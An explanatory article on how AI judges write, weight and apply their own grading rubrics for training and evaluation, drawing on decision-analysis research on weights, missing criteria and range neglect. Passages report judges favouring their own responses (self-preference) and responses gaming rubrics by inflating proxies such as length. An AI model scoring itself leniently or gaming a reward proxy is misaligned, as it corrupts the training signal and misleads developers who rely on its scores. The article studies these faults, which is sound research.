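# What goes wrong when AI judges invent and weigh their own grading criteria

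## How an AI judge turns its own criteria into a score

An AI judge is a language model that grades a language model's answers, sometimes its own. Developers use judges to compare models, to pick the best of several answers and to supply the reward signal in training. Many judges now use a rubric instead of giving each response one overall mark. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, usually with weights. Each criterion states one property of a good response, such as "the code runs". The judge gives a verdict on each criterion, normally pass or fail, and a formula multiplies each verdict by the criterion's weight and adds up the results to get the score. A rubric is self-written if the model that applies it also wrote it.

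Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which studies how to compare options on several criteria at once, has used the same weighted sum since the 1970s. Its practitioners have described how the sum goes wrong: weights do not measure what people think they measure, the value of one criterion depends on another, one quality is counted several times, or rankings flip when someone adds an option. It is an open question how many of these faults also occur when a model invents the criteria and a training run uses the total before anyone has looked at it.

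### Why graders write criteria

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scorer rates them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and much of programming, the scorer can be an ordinary program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests. Most other work has no such check. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, gives writing a research report as a typical example. For such tasks, it has the model critique its own answers using rubrics.

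The older way to score responses that couldn't be checked directly was a reward model, a network that learns from many human comparisons to give each response a single number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to pick up surface features like length and formatting. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has dropped them. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model in training judges its own responses on tasks that are hard to verify, guided by rubrics. DeepSeek doesn't say in the report who writes those rubrics.

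A rubric replaces one vague question with several narrow ones and leaves a record of the answers. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for this kind of grading, that separate verdicts let a developer see which criteria the judge applies unreliably and which ones a model keeps failing, which a single overall mark would hide.

### From the prompt to the total

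In the baseline procedure of *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge reads the prompt before seeing any response, with instructions not to answer it. It identifies the type of task and the constraints stated in the prompt, then sketches what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail. It then writes four to seven criteria, each as a question that can be checked independently of the others. The benchmark *RubricBench* (2026) calls such rubrics "self-generated" and compares them with human ones.

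Other set-ups give the rubric writer more guidance. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) supplies a Model Spec, a document that describes how a model should behave and why. Few published set-ups come closer to pure self-grading. One model, Qwen 3.6-27B, invents the prompts, writes the criteria, judges the responses and is itself the model in training. It also vets its own rubrics, keeping a task only if it judges that a model answer passes every criterion, that the criteria agree with the spec, and that at least one fresh response fails a criterion, so that the task is not trivial.

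The next step is to weight the criteria. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) divides current methods into those that count all criteria equally and those that attach explicit importance weights. SIGMA counts them equally. In *From Structure to Validity* (2026), the model that writes the rubric rates each criterion's importance from 1 to 5, and the program divides each rating by the total so that the weights add up to one. People can also set the weights, as annotators did for *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents.

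The judge then compares the response with each criterion and returns a verdict of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Rao and Callison-Burch send each criterion to the judge in a separate call to limit halo, the tendency of a judge to let one impression of a response affect its verdicts on separate criteria. Verdicts can still be wrong, even when the judge did not help write the criteria. On student answers to a university chemistry exam, Gemini-3-Flash applied criteria that human graders had already used and agreed with the humans on 78.0% of 819 verdicts, and on 80.7% after it had seen five graded examples.

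The last step is arithmetic. For a prompt *x*, a response *y* and *k* criteria with weights *w* and verdicts *v*, the score is

$$S(x,y)=\frac{w_1v_1(x,y)+w_2v_2(x,y)+\dots+w_kv_k(x,y)}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_k}$$

The numerator is the weighted sum. Dividing it by the total weight (normalisation) puts the score between 0 and 1 when all weights are positive, and makes scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. It doesn't change which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, because it divides both sums by the same number. Some rubrics contain penalties, criteria with negative weights. Autorubric subtracts these from the numerator, leaves them out of the denominator, and sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

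A developer can use the score to rank responses. Zhang and colleagues draw 16 responses to each prompt, discard those that violate any part of the spec, and fine-tune the model on the remaining response with the highest rubric score. A developer can also use the score directly as a reward for the policy, the model in training. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and GRPO compares each response's score with the group's average. It then makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average, usually after dividing that distance by the group's standard deviation.

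Some evidence suggests that a self-written rubric can teach a policy something useful. In SIGMA's reinforcement learning, the reward is the rubric score multiplied by the share of the spec's sections that the response complies with. Training on this reward reduced the model's score for carrying out harmful requests on the AgentHarm benchmark from 22.6 to 14.9, and its rate of unethical acts in simulated office scenarios from 79.1% to 9.0%. Training on the rubric score alone reduced the AgentHarm score to 16.1 but had little effect in the office scenarios. These results used equal weights and reflect the whole pipeline, so they don't show how good the individual scores were.

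### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI took rubrics, which had been used for evaluation, and applied them to reinforcement learning. Much of the later work follows their formula. They used about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 scientific ones. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones. Both models were given a reference answer for each prompt, and they wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, and the policy was the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. None of these rubrics is self-written, since the writer, the judge and the policy are different models.

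The rubric writer sorts each criterion into one of four categories:

- *Essential* criteria cover critical facts or safety checks.
- *Important* criteria cover key reasoning, completeness or clarity.
- *Optional* criteria cover helpful style or extra depth.
- *Pitfall* criteria cover mistakes and omissions that are common for that prompt.

One prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Recommending about 150 milliequivalents is labeled essential, explaining why the first correction should only be partial is labeled important, and interpreting the patient's base deficit is labeled optional. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the categories with hand-picked numbers: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall. They say pitfalls are worded positively ("The response avoids misinformation"),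 so that a pass adds to the score.

Under the instructions given to the medical rubric writer, a response that lacks an essential element is invalid, but the scoring formula doesn't enforce this. Because the formula adds up points, such a response only misses 1.0 points, which it can make up on other criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues call this sum explicit aggregation. The judge assesses each criterion separately, and a formula combines the verdicts. They compare it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the response together with the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. The criteria are the same, but no one sets their weights, so any weighting happens inside the model.

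Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results. It beat training on a plain 1-to-10 rating without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations graded on physicians' criteria, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weighted sums easier to interpret and control but potentially brittle, and leave the choice to the user. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt worked less well than writing a rubric for each one. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, policies trained with rubrics written using reference answers reached 35.9%, against 34.8% with rubrics written by people. Policies trained with rubrics written without reference answers, as when a judge works from the prompt alone, reached only 32.0%.

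The weights seemed to matter little. Gunjal and colleagues got a HealthBench score of 38.8% without the category labels and 37.2% with them. Similarly, *From Structure to Validity* reports that in evaluation, with the criteria and verdicts held fixed, other ways of weighting and combining them brought no consistent gain in accuracy. But both findings are averages over many prompts, and an average can stay the same even when two particular responses switch order.

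### The rubric score as a value model

MCDA grew up around decisions in which no option is best on every count, such as where to store nuclear waste or which road to build. An older British government manual, *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), credits Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa with the first complete account of it, in 1976. An analyst lists the options and the criteria, finds out how each option performs on each criterion, asks the people responsible how much the criteria matter, and combines the answers. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives the standard formula as

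$$V=(v_1\times w_1)+(v_2\times w_2)+(v_3\times w_3)+\dots$$

Here each *v* measures how desirable the option's performance on one criterion is, typically on a scale from 0 to 100, and the weights add up to one. This is the additive value model. If the options are responses and each *v* is a verdict of either 0 or 1, the model is the rubric score. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, points out that anyone who scores and weights is implicitly using an additive value function. The arithmetic therefore works only for preferences that fit a sum, and mathematicians have worked out which ones do.

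The British guide and SIGMA differ less in their formulas than in who carries out the work around them. In the British guide, subject experts assess how the options perform, a separate group of stakeholders supplies the preferences, and an independent reviewer checks the work. The analysis ends by testing whether other plausible weights would change the order, and the 2009 manual states that the method should help people think, not make the decision for them. In SIGMA, one model fills all these roles, and in any GRPO run the update uses the score as is.

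### Two responses to a coding prompt

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that merges two sorted lists into one. The judge writes four criteria, with weights from 1 to 5, and grades two responses. Response A has working code and tests, but no explanation and a messy layout. Response B has tests, a clear explanation and a tidy layout, but its code does not run.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
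|---|---|---|---|
| The code runs | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Includes tests | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains the approach | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Tidy layout | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 12 | 8 | 7 |

A scores 8/12, or 0.67, and B scores 7/12, or 0.58. Both include tests, so that criterion doesn't affect which one ranks higher. The remaining weights add 5 to A's score and 3 + 1 to B's, so A leads by only one point even though A works and B does not.

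Other published weighting rules do not preserve A's lead over B. Under the guidelines of Gunjal and colleagues, criteria weighted 5, 3 and 1 count as essential, important and optional, and these categories have weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. A then gets 1.0 + 0.7 and B gets 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3, so they tie at 1.7 out of 2.7. With equal weights, as in SIGMA's rubric score, B wins by three criteria to two, and a GRPO update on that score would push the policy towards B's code, which does not run. A single penalty can also put B ahead under the original weights. If the rubric deducted 2 points for altering the input lists, and A altered them, A would fall to 6/12 under Autorubric's rule, behind B.

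Under implicit aggregation, a judge that reads the whole rubric might still favor A, giving it a 7 and B a 2, because a function that does not run is of little use. It could also give the explanation too much weight and favor B, and its rating would not show which weights it had used.

For the explicit sum, at least, one can write down what has to be true if the higher score is to belong to the better response:

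- The rubric covers everything that matters, since a property outside it adds nothing to the score.
- Each verdict is correct, and the judge reaches it without letting the rest of the response colour it.
- Each weight measures what a pass instead of a fail on that criterion is worth, relative to the other criteria.
- Enough passes on minor criteria can make up for a fail on a major one.
- The worth of a pass on one criterion does not depend on the verdicts on the others (preferential independence), so that an explanation earns its 3 points whether or not the code runs.
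- No two criteria reward the same underlying quality.
- The criteria, weights and verdicts stay the same whichever responses the judge compares, so that a third response cannot reverse the order of A and B.

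## Which criteria a judge proposes, and what it leaves out

A weighted sum can only count qualities for which the rubric has a criterion. Decision analysts therefore settle the criteria before they discuss weights, and they have standards for the whole set. In their 1976 account, Keeney and Raiffa named five properties of a good one:

- *Complete*: it covers every consequence that matters to the choice.
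- *Operational*: someone can find out how each option does on each criterion.
- *Decomposable*: one can assess an option on one criterion without knowing how it does on the others.
- *Non-redundant*: no consequence counts twice.
- *Concise*: it is as small as the other four properties allow.

These properties conflict, because each criterion added for completeness makes the set longer and overlap more likely. Keeney later extended the list to nine properties. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) also sets standards for the measure behind a single criterion, which should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable.

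### Why weights cannot make up for a missing criterion

If "The code runs" is deleted from the rubric for the merge-function prompt, Response A, whose code works, passes only the criterion on tests and scores 3/7, or 0.43. Response B, whose code does not run, passes all three remaining criteria and scores 7/7. B now leads by four points, whereas A led by one point under the full rubric.

No choice of weights reverses this. If the weights for tests, explanation and layout are *t*, *e* and *l*, then

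$$S(B)-S(A)=\frac{e+l}{t+e+l}$$

which is above zero for any positive weights. A developer can shrink *e* and *l* until the two responses almost tie, but A never gets ahead. More careful verdicts don't help either, because all the verdicts here are correct. Another criterion can stand in for the missing one only if the two go together. Had the rubric required tests that pass, and not merely tests, B would have failed it.

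A wrong weight is easier to fix than a missing criterion. The verdicts are already recorded, so a developer can change the weight and recompute every score. To fix a missing criterion, someone has to notice that it is missing and then get a new verdict on every response. *RubricArmor* (2026), a method for improving model-written rubrics, gives an example in which the rubric lacks an essential criterion and a factual error in the response goes unchecked.

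### How much people forget

People who know a subject can still fail to list much of what matters to them in it, contrary to what researchers had generally assumed. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to write down every objective relevant to choosing an MBA programme, a choice the students had recently made. The students then ticked the relevant items on a master list of 28 and marked the ones that matched something they had already written. The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 items on average. They had thought of 6.0 of these unaided and recognised the other 7.6 only when they saw them.

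People given a long list might tick objectives they hardly care about, so the students also ranked theirs by importance. Of the 62 students, 71% had missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10% had missed the most important one.

*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports that people listed more objectives, of the same quality, when they saw the names of categories to think about. Challenging them to do better also helped if they were warned that they had missed important objectives. A developer could add either prompt to the instructions for a model that writes rubrics, though these experiments were on people.

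### Criteria from language models

In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert compared objectives written by language models with those professional analysts had already published for the same six decisions. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-2, and each set of objectives was rated on nine properties, according to *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality*, a summary from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

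Most of the objectives were reasonable individually, but the sets were much worse. They left out important considerations, included inessential ones, overlapped and were not decomposable. Keeney looked at two of the lists, and MCI's *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins*, a report from Siebert's university, quotes him as calling them better than most individuals could manage but unfit for a high-quality decision analysis. Step-by-step guidance and corrections from experts improved the results. However, these were objectives for organisations and public policy, not rubrics for grading text.

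*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) studies something closer to a judge that grades by its own rubric. In its framework, GER-Eval, a model reads a task description, writes criteria with scales and then scores outputs on them. The paper tests five models from 2024 on four datasets: dialogue replies, answers to user instructions, news summaries and summaries of biomedical papers. The models wrote criteria for each dataset, usually five to eight, so each rubric covers a type of task rather than a single prompt.

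When the models saw only the task description, between 67% and 92% of their distinct criteria, depending on the model, matched one that people had written for the same dataset. This is encouraging about the criteria the models proposed, but it doesn't measure how many of the human criteria they left out. A model that wrote only one criterion would score 100% if that criterion was on the human list, however long the list was.

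GER-Eval also shows that different models can apply the same criterion differently. When other models applied the dialogue criteria that Llama-3.3-70B had written, the agreement between them ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. On biomedical summaries, agreement stayed below 0.2 for every criterion, whether Llama or GPT-4o had written it. A developer who keeps the rubric but replaces the judge may therefore end up measuring something different.

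In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) measured omissions by having Qwen3-14B write rubrics for health questions from HealthBench and comparing them with physicians' rubrics. They counted a physician's criterion as missed if nothing in the model's rubric reached a similarity of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, the model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of its own criteria matched nothing the physicians had written. The exact figures mean little because they depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.1, the share of the model's criteria without a match drops to 9%.

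In one of the questions, someone in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians gave points for specific first aid, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first or massaging the womb if there is heavy bleeding after the birth. The model's ten criteria covered urgent transfer and danger signs, but not this first aid.

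The same rubric also has five criteria, out of ten, that describe good conduct, such as not downplaying the urgency, but carry negative points. A response that met all ten criteria would gain 17 points and lose 17, scoring 0. Faults like this may help explain why answers to 300 questions averaged −0.035 under the model's rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics. The two sets of scores also ranked the answers quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.43.

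Dhole and Agichtein got better rubrics by showing the model what physicians had written for 20 similar questions. The share of missed criteria fell to 41% and the correlation rose to as much as 0.55, though the rubrics became more redundant.

### A catalogue of faults

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, sorted such faults into a taxonomy called RIFT. They built it from 85 rubrics and 255 expert annotations over four rounds of revision. The rubrics came from two human-written collections and three model-written ones, so RIFT is not specific to self-written rubrics. It now has nine failure modes:

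| Failure mode | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | Terms such as "clear" have no objective anchor |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check facts without a reference or procedure |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the prompt requires |
| Rigid | A criterion is stricter or narrower than the prompt |
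| Redundant criteria | Two or more criteria score the same behaviour |
| Hackability | A response can reach the top score by inflating a proxy, such as length |
| Misaligned | A criterion grades the wrong objective |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points offset a failure on the core requirement |

Their example of missing criteria is a rubric that grades only tone and grammar when the prompt asks for a 200-word email with a subject line. The table has counterparts for most of Keeney and Raiffa's properties, but not for decomposability. The criteria in a rubric can all be clear, relevant and distinct even if the value of one depends on another.

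Reading a rubric's criteria is a poor way to find what it omits. Aich and colleagues deleted half the criteria from each of 60 human-written rubrics, then had GPT-5.5, in the role of five specialists, vote on whether each remaining criterion was essential. The average result stayed about the same, because the votes covered only the criteria that remained. A strong model also wasn't very good at spotting faults directly. Given 540 rubrics, most deliberately damaged in one of eight ways, Claude Opus 4.8 named the right fault, or correctly found none, in 56.7% of cases. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

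### Whether a self-written rubric helps the judge

An incomplete rubric might still be better than none. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested this with two small models, Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each model wrote a checklist, and a copy of it trained to compare responses then picked the better of two, with or without the checklist. In every pair, the worse response had the more polished style. The judge gave one overall decision, so the method is closer to implicit aggregation than to a weighted sum.

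| Rubric | Accuracy, Tulu3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Self-written, drawn at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Self-written, rated good by GPT-5 | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Self-written, rated poor by GPT-5 | 39.6% | 49.3% |

On average, the checklists had almost no effect. Most barely changed the judge's confidence in the right answer, though good ones helped the judge a lot and poor ones misled it. The gap between good and poor checklists comes partly from how they were rated, because GPT-5 judged each one partly on how well it separated the better response from the worse one.

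A cleaner test is to keep the same judge and change which model writes the rubric. Across four benchmarks, Tulu3's average accuracy was 55.0% without a rubric, 52.8% with its own rubrics and 70.4% with rubrics from Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding figures were 74.7%, 75.6% and 78.4%. The small judges could not reliably write a good rubric, though they could follow one. The larger model may also have put some of its own knowledge of the right answer into the criteria.

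*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its method refines model-written rubrics before use, and the refined rubrics beat those from a direct prompt in all 15 combinations of five judges and three benchmarks, by 3% to 12% in relative terms.

### What makes a judge strict

Model-written rubrics also contain criteria that nobody asked for. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* while studying why some judges are stricter than others. They built a task with known correct verdicts, in which an agent inspects a simulated cloud system and reports its security weaknesses. Of 72 reports, 24 were correct and 48 had one planted flaw. A report had to pass every criterion, so the verdict did not depend on a weighted sum.

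In tests that varied one factor at a time, the content of the criteria mattered most. Of the correct reports, 95.8% passed with six hand-written criteria, but only 4.2% passed with twelve criteria from Claude Opus 5.5. Both rubrics caught every flawed report. Nearly all the needless failures came from criteria on content the task did not require, such as advice on how to fix a weakness.

The format of the criteria and the choice of judge mattered much less. Turning the checklist into a paragraph or into ratings from 1 to 5 moved the pass rate by a few points, as did swapping one Claude model for another. Only Claude models were tested as judges. Format did matter on one dataset, RAGTruth, where people had marked which responses were faithful to their sources. With ten criteria, 41% of the faithful responses passed when the criteria were a checklist and 75% passed when they were a paragraph.

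Allowing one failed criterion, rather than requiring all to pass, raised the share of correct reports that passed another model-written rubric from 5.6% to 69.4%. Small errors compound when every criterion must pass. If ten criteria each wrongly fail 5% of correct responses, independently of one another, only about 60% of correct responses (0.95<sup>10</sup>) pass all ten.

To find which criteria caused correct reports to fail, Asgari and colleagues used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. If criteria are added to an empty rubric in random order, the verdict turns from pass to fail at the first criterion the report fails. If the report fails *n* criteria, each is equally likely to come first, so each gets 1/*n* of the blame and the rest get none. Adding up a criterion's shares over the correct reports gives its share of the blame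 for these failures. Under one model-written rubric, 34 of 36 correct reports failed.

With a weighted sum, the calculation is trivial because each failed criterion lowers the score by its own weight. A superfluous criterion does less damage in this case, since it takes a few points from a correct report instead of failing it. But it still puts a report with unrequested advice above an equally correct one without it.

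The hand-written rubric also had a gap. Some of the simulated systems had a real weakness that the rubric's author had not planned for, and the rubric caught none of the reports that omitted this weakness.

### Criteria drift

People often change their criteria while they grade. Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift after observing it in 2024 with EvalGen, a tool in which users and a language model write evaluation criteria together. Siro and colleagues recount that criteria often emerged only once users were working with actual outputs.

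Drift is a fault if it leaves early and late responses graded by different standards. But the MBA study suggests that even careful people will drift, because they recognise objectives they couldn't recall unaided. A response that lacks something can remind a grader that it matters, as the master list did. A grader who then regrades the earlier responses has learned something about what they want. Adding a criterion to justify a verdict already reached is harder to defend. A judge that writes its rubric before seeing any response, as in the baseline of *Support Vector Rubrics*, avoids that risk but can't learn from the responses.

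A model revising its own rubric is supposed to find out what someone else wants. Asgari and colleagues had Claude Opus review the hand-written criteria for gaps and ambiguities over four rounds, without any graded examples. Opus added criteria requiring repair advice, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another.

They also had a model write test reports to check a rubric. Using that rubric, the judge gave the intended verdict on at least 71 of 72 test reports, yet it passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. The tests didn't reveal the problem because the model had written them to the same mistaken standard as the rubric. SIGMA's vetting, which checks that a model answer passes every criterion, could miss faults for the same reason.

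Outside information worked much better. After Opus saw pass-or-fail labels for 36 reports, its revised rubric passed at least 80% of correct reports and still caught the flaws. Opus also added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, which caught all the omissions that the hand-written rubric had missed. When Opus later reviewed this rubric without labels, it deleted the question as too vague in nearly every case, and the share of these omissions that the rubric caught fell to 25% in one run and 8% in another. Drift in a model's criteria therefore seems to reflect learning only when the model has evidence of what people want.

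### Self-preference

Judges can also favour their own responses even when applying criteria that someone else wrote. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on criteria that people wrote or that a program could check. They measured how often each judge wrongly passed a response on a criterion, then divided the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for responses from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

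On LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is a software test, GPT-5 had a self-preference ratio of 20. It was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the ratio is based on a small number of errors. Harder-to-spot mistakes in GPT-5's own responses don't seem to explain the ratio, which was still between 7 and 15 when Pombal and colleagues compared only responses of similar difficulty, except in the easiest group, where it fell to 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, and Qwen3-235B showed no self-preference on this benchmark. On simple instructions such as "no commas", only two judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

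HealthBench has no program to check the verdicts, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points too high out of 100, and Gemma-3-4B nearly 11. The Llama models did not consistently favour themselves. Judges favoured themselves more when comparing responses in pairs than when using rubrics.

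When a model trains on its own verdicts, it has written every response in the group it grades. If it gives them all the same bonus, GRPO removes that bonus by subtracting the group's average score. This subtraction doesn't correct for leniency on particular criteria, because that leniency hides the difference between responses that meet a criterion and responses that fail it.

A self-written rubric could also cause self-preference if the model picks criteria that its own responses tend to meet. Asgari and colleagues warn that a rubric can come to reflect a model family's standards this way even without training. In their experiments, criteria moved towards the reviser's idea of a good report, but the results don't show that the reviser's own reports then score higher, so this source of self-preference is only suspected.

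## What a weight means, and how judges come by one

Someone choosing a job may say that salary matters most, and still turn down an offer that pays ten marks more and is worse in every other way. Pöyhönen (1998) uses a similar case in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* to show that the meaning of a statement about importance is unclear. The weights in a weighted sum must specify how much the extra ten marks are worth relative to the other differences between the jobs.

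In the additive value model, an option scores 0 on a criterion if it has the worst level among the options and 1 if it has the best. MCDA calls the change from worst to best a swing. A full swing on one criterion raises the total by that criterion's weight. If salary has a weight of 0.6 and holidays 0.3, half a swing in salary makes up for a full swing in holidays. *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis* (Morton and Fasolo, 2009) therefore describes weights as "exchange rates". Salary's weight measures the value of the swing, not the importance of salary in general, so it has to change when the swing does. If every extra unit of salary is worth the same, halving the range of salaries halves salary's weight relative to the others.

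### Swing weighting and the trade-off method

Analysts have ways of asking for weights that keep the swings in view. Suppose someone is choosing a flat. The rents on offer run from €1,500 down to €1,000 a month, the commutes from 60 down to 20 minutes, and the floor areas from 40 up to 50 square metres. Swing weighting then goes as follows:

1. The analyst describes an imaginary flat that is worst on everything: €1,500, 60 minutes and 40 square metres.
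2. The person says which one of these they would most like to move to its best level. They choose the rent, and that swing gets 100 points.
3. They rate the other swings against it, giving 60 points to the shorter commute and 40 to the extra space.
4. The analyst divides by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commute and 0.2 for space.

The trade-off method, which Keeney and Raiffa introduced, doesn't ask for points at all. The person only has to say when two imaginary flats are equally good:

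1. The person ranks the swings as before, and the largest one, rent, becomes the yardstick.
2. The analyst offers a flat with the best commute but the worst rent and space, and a second flat with the worst commute and space but a lower rent. The analyst adjusts the second rent until the person doesn't mind which flat they get. This happens at €1,200.
3. The commute swing is therefore worth as much as a €300 cut in rent. If each euro counts the same, this is 300/500 of the rent swing, so the weight of commute is 0.6 times the weight of rent.
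4. The same comparison for space ends at €1,300, which makes its weight 0.4 times that of rent.
5. Since the weights add up to one, rent gets 1/(1 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5, commute 0.3 and space 0.2.

The two methods agree here because the answers were made up to be consistent. Real answers depend on whether people start with the least or the most important criterion. In one older method, people give 10 points to the least important criterion and work upwards, and Pöyhönen notes that someone might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. Swing weighting starts by giving 100 to the most important criterion, and the same person might then give the same criteria 70, 80, 90 and 100. The top criterion gets 50% of the total weight with the older method and 29% with swing weighting. Pöyhönen attributes the difference to people mostly using the numbers to express a ranking.

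The trade-off method also starts from an initial value. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, tested the method on 336 people and found that anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to that value, had a significant effect on the weights. In the flat example, someone who starts at €1,500 and stops too early, at €1,250, values the commute at 0.5 of the rent swing instead of 0.6. Comparing every criterion with both the most and the least important one reduced the bias.

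### Range neglect

Suppose the expensive flats are gone and the remaining rents run from €1,100 to €1,000. The rent swing is a fifth of what it was, so it should get 20 points instead of 100, and the weights become 0.17 for rent, 0.50 for commute and 0.33 for space. A person who keeps the old weights will accept 40 more minutes of commuting to save €100, even though they just said that avoiding those 40 minutes was worth €300.

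Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges of attributes and found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. The shortfall was larger when people stated ratios directly than when the weights came from a regression. Their index of range sensitivity is 1 for a full adjustment and 0 for none. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that the index ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 in the 1993 study, with a mean of 0.34.

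How the analyst asks for weights makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-offs. Fischer argued that the more a question makes people compare differences in value across criteria, the more their weights respond to the range.

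Even with an index of 0.62, the wrong option can rank first. Monat describes a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The cheapest car costs $15,900. The most expensive costs $16,100 and is the best on everything except price. If each criterion is scored from 0 for the worst car on offer to 10 for the best, the cheapest car wins by 7.0 to 3.0, although it costs only $200 less. Full adjustment reduces the weight of price to 0.18, and the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With the weights that Monat calculates for an index of 0.62, the weight of price is 0.51 and the cheapest car still wins, by 5.1 to 4.9.

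Monat proposes leaving the importance weights alone and fixing the ends of each scale in advance. A buyer might decide that a television costing $6,000 scores 0 and one costing $4,000 scores 10, whichever televisions the shop has. Morton and Fasolo prefer swing or trade-off questions. They consider direct questions about importance "meaningless and refuse to answer them", although they allow that people's answers may reflect something real that isn't a weight in the MCDA sense.

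### What the swing is when a criterion is pass or fail

For a pass/fail criterion, the swing runs from fail to pass. The criterion's wording fixes both ends, much as in Monat's scheme, so the range doesn't shrink just because the responses are similar. The weight should measure how much better a passing response is than a failing one that is otherwise just as good.

The likely mistake is to weight a criterion by its topic. Accuracy matters a great deal in a medical answer, but one accuracy criterion may be about a drug's dose and another about the year a regulator approved it. A judge that rates both 5 out of 5 because they concern accuracy makes the same mistake as the flat hunter who gives rent half the weight when the rents differ by only €100.

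In the merge-function example, Response A has working code and Response B does not, and A leads by 8 points to 7. Suppose the judge adds the criterion "The comments state the running time correctly", which A fails and B passes. If the judge gives it a weight of 5 because it concerns accuracy, B wins by 12 points to 8, out of 17. A user answering swing questions might give 100 points to code that runs, 30 to tests, 20 to the explanation, and 5 each to the layout and the comment. A then wins by 130 points to 60, out of 160. A judge can't give such weights on the usual scales. Ratings from 1 to 5 allow a ratio of at most 5 to 1 between two criteria, and the categories in *Rubrics as Rewards* allow just over 3 to 1, but this user's largest weight is 20 times the smallest.

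Some criteria have no effect on the ranking whatever their weight. The gap between two responses is

$$S(A)-S(B)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,[v_k(A)-v_k(B)]}{\sum_k w_k}$$

and a criterion on which both get the same verdict adds nothing to the numerator. Both responses include tests, so raising the weight of that criterion from 3 to 300 can't change their order. It does add to the denominator, which pushes both scores up towards 1 and narrows the gap between them. GRPO cancels the narrowing if it divides by the group's standard deviation, but an average over many prompts would still look better. This is no reason to drop the weight if the judge will go on to grade other responses, because one of them may fail.

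### Numbers, categories and averages

The simplest way to get weights from a judge is to show it the whole rubric and ask for numbers, which requires it to compare all the criteria at once. *Not All Criteria Matter* cites evidence that language models give inconsistent numerical ratings and that anchoring affects them when they judge several attributes.

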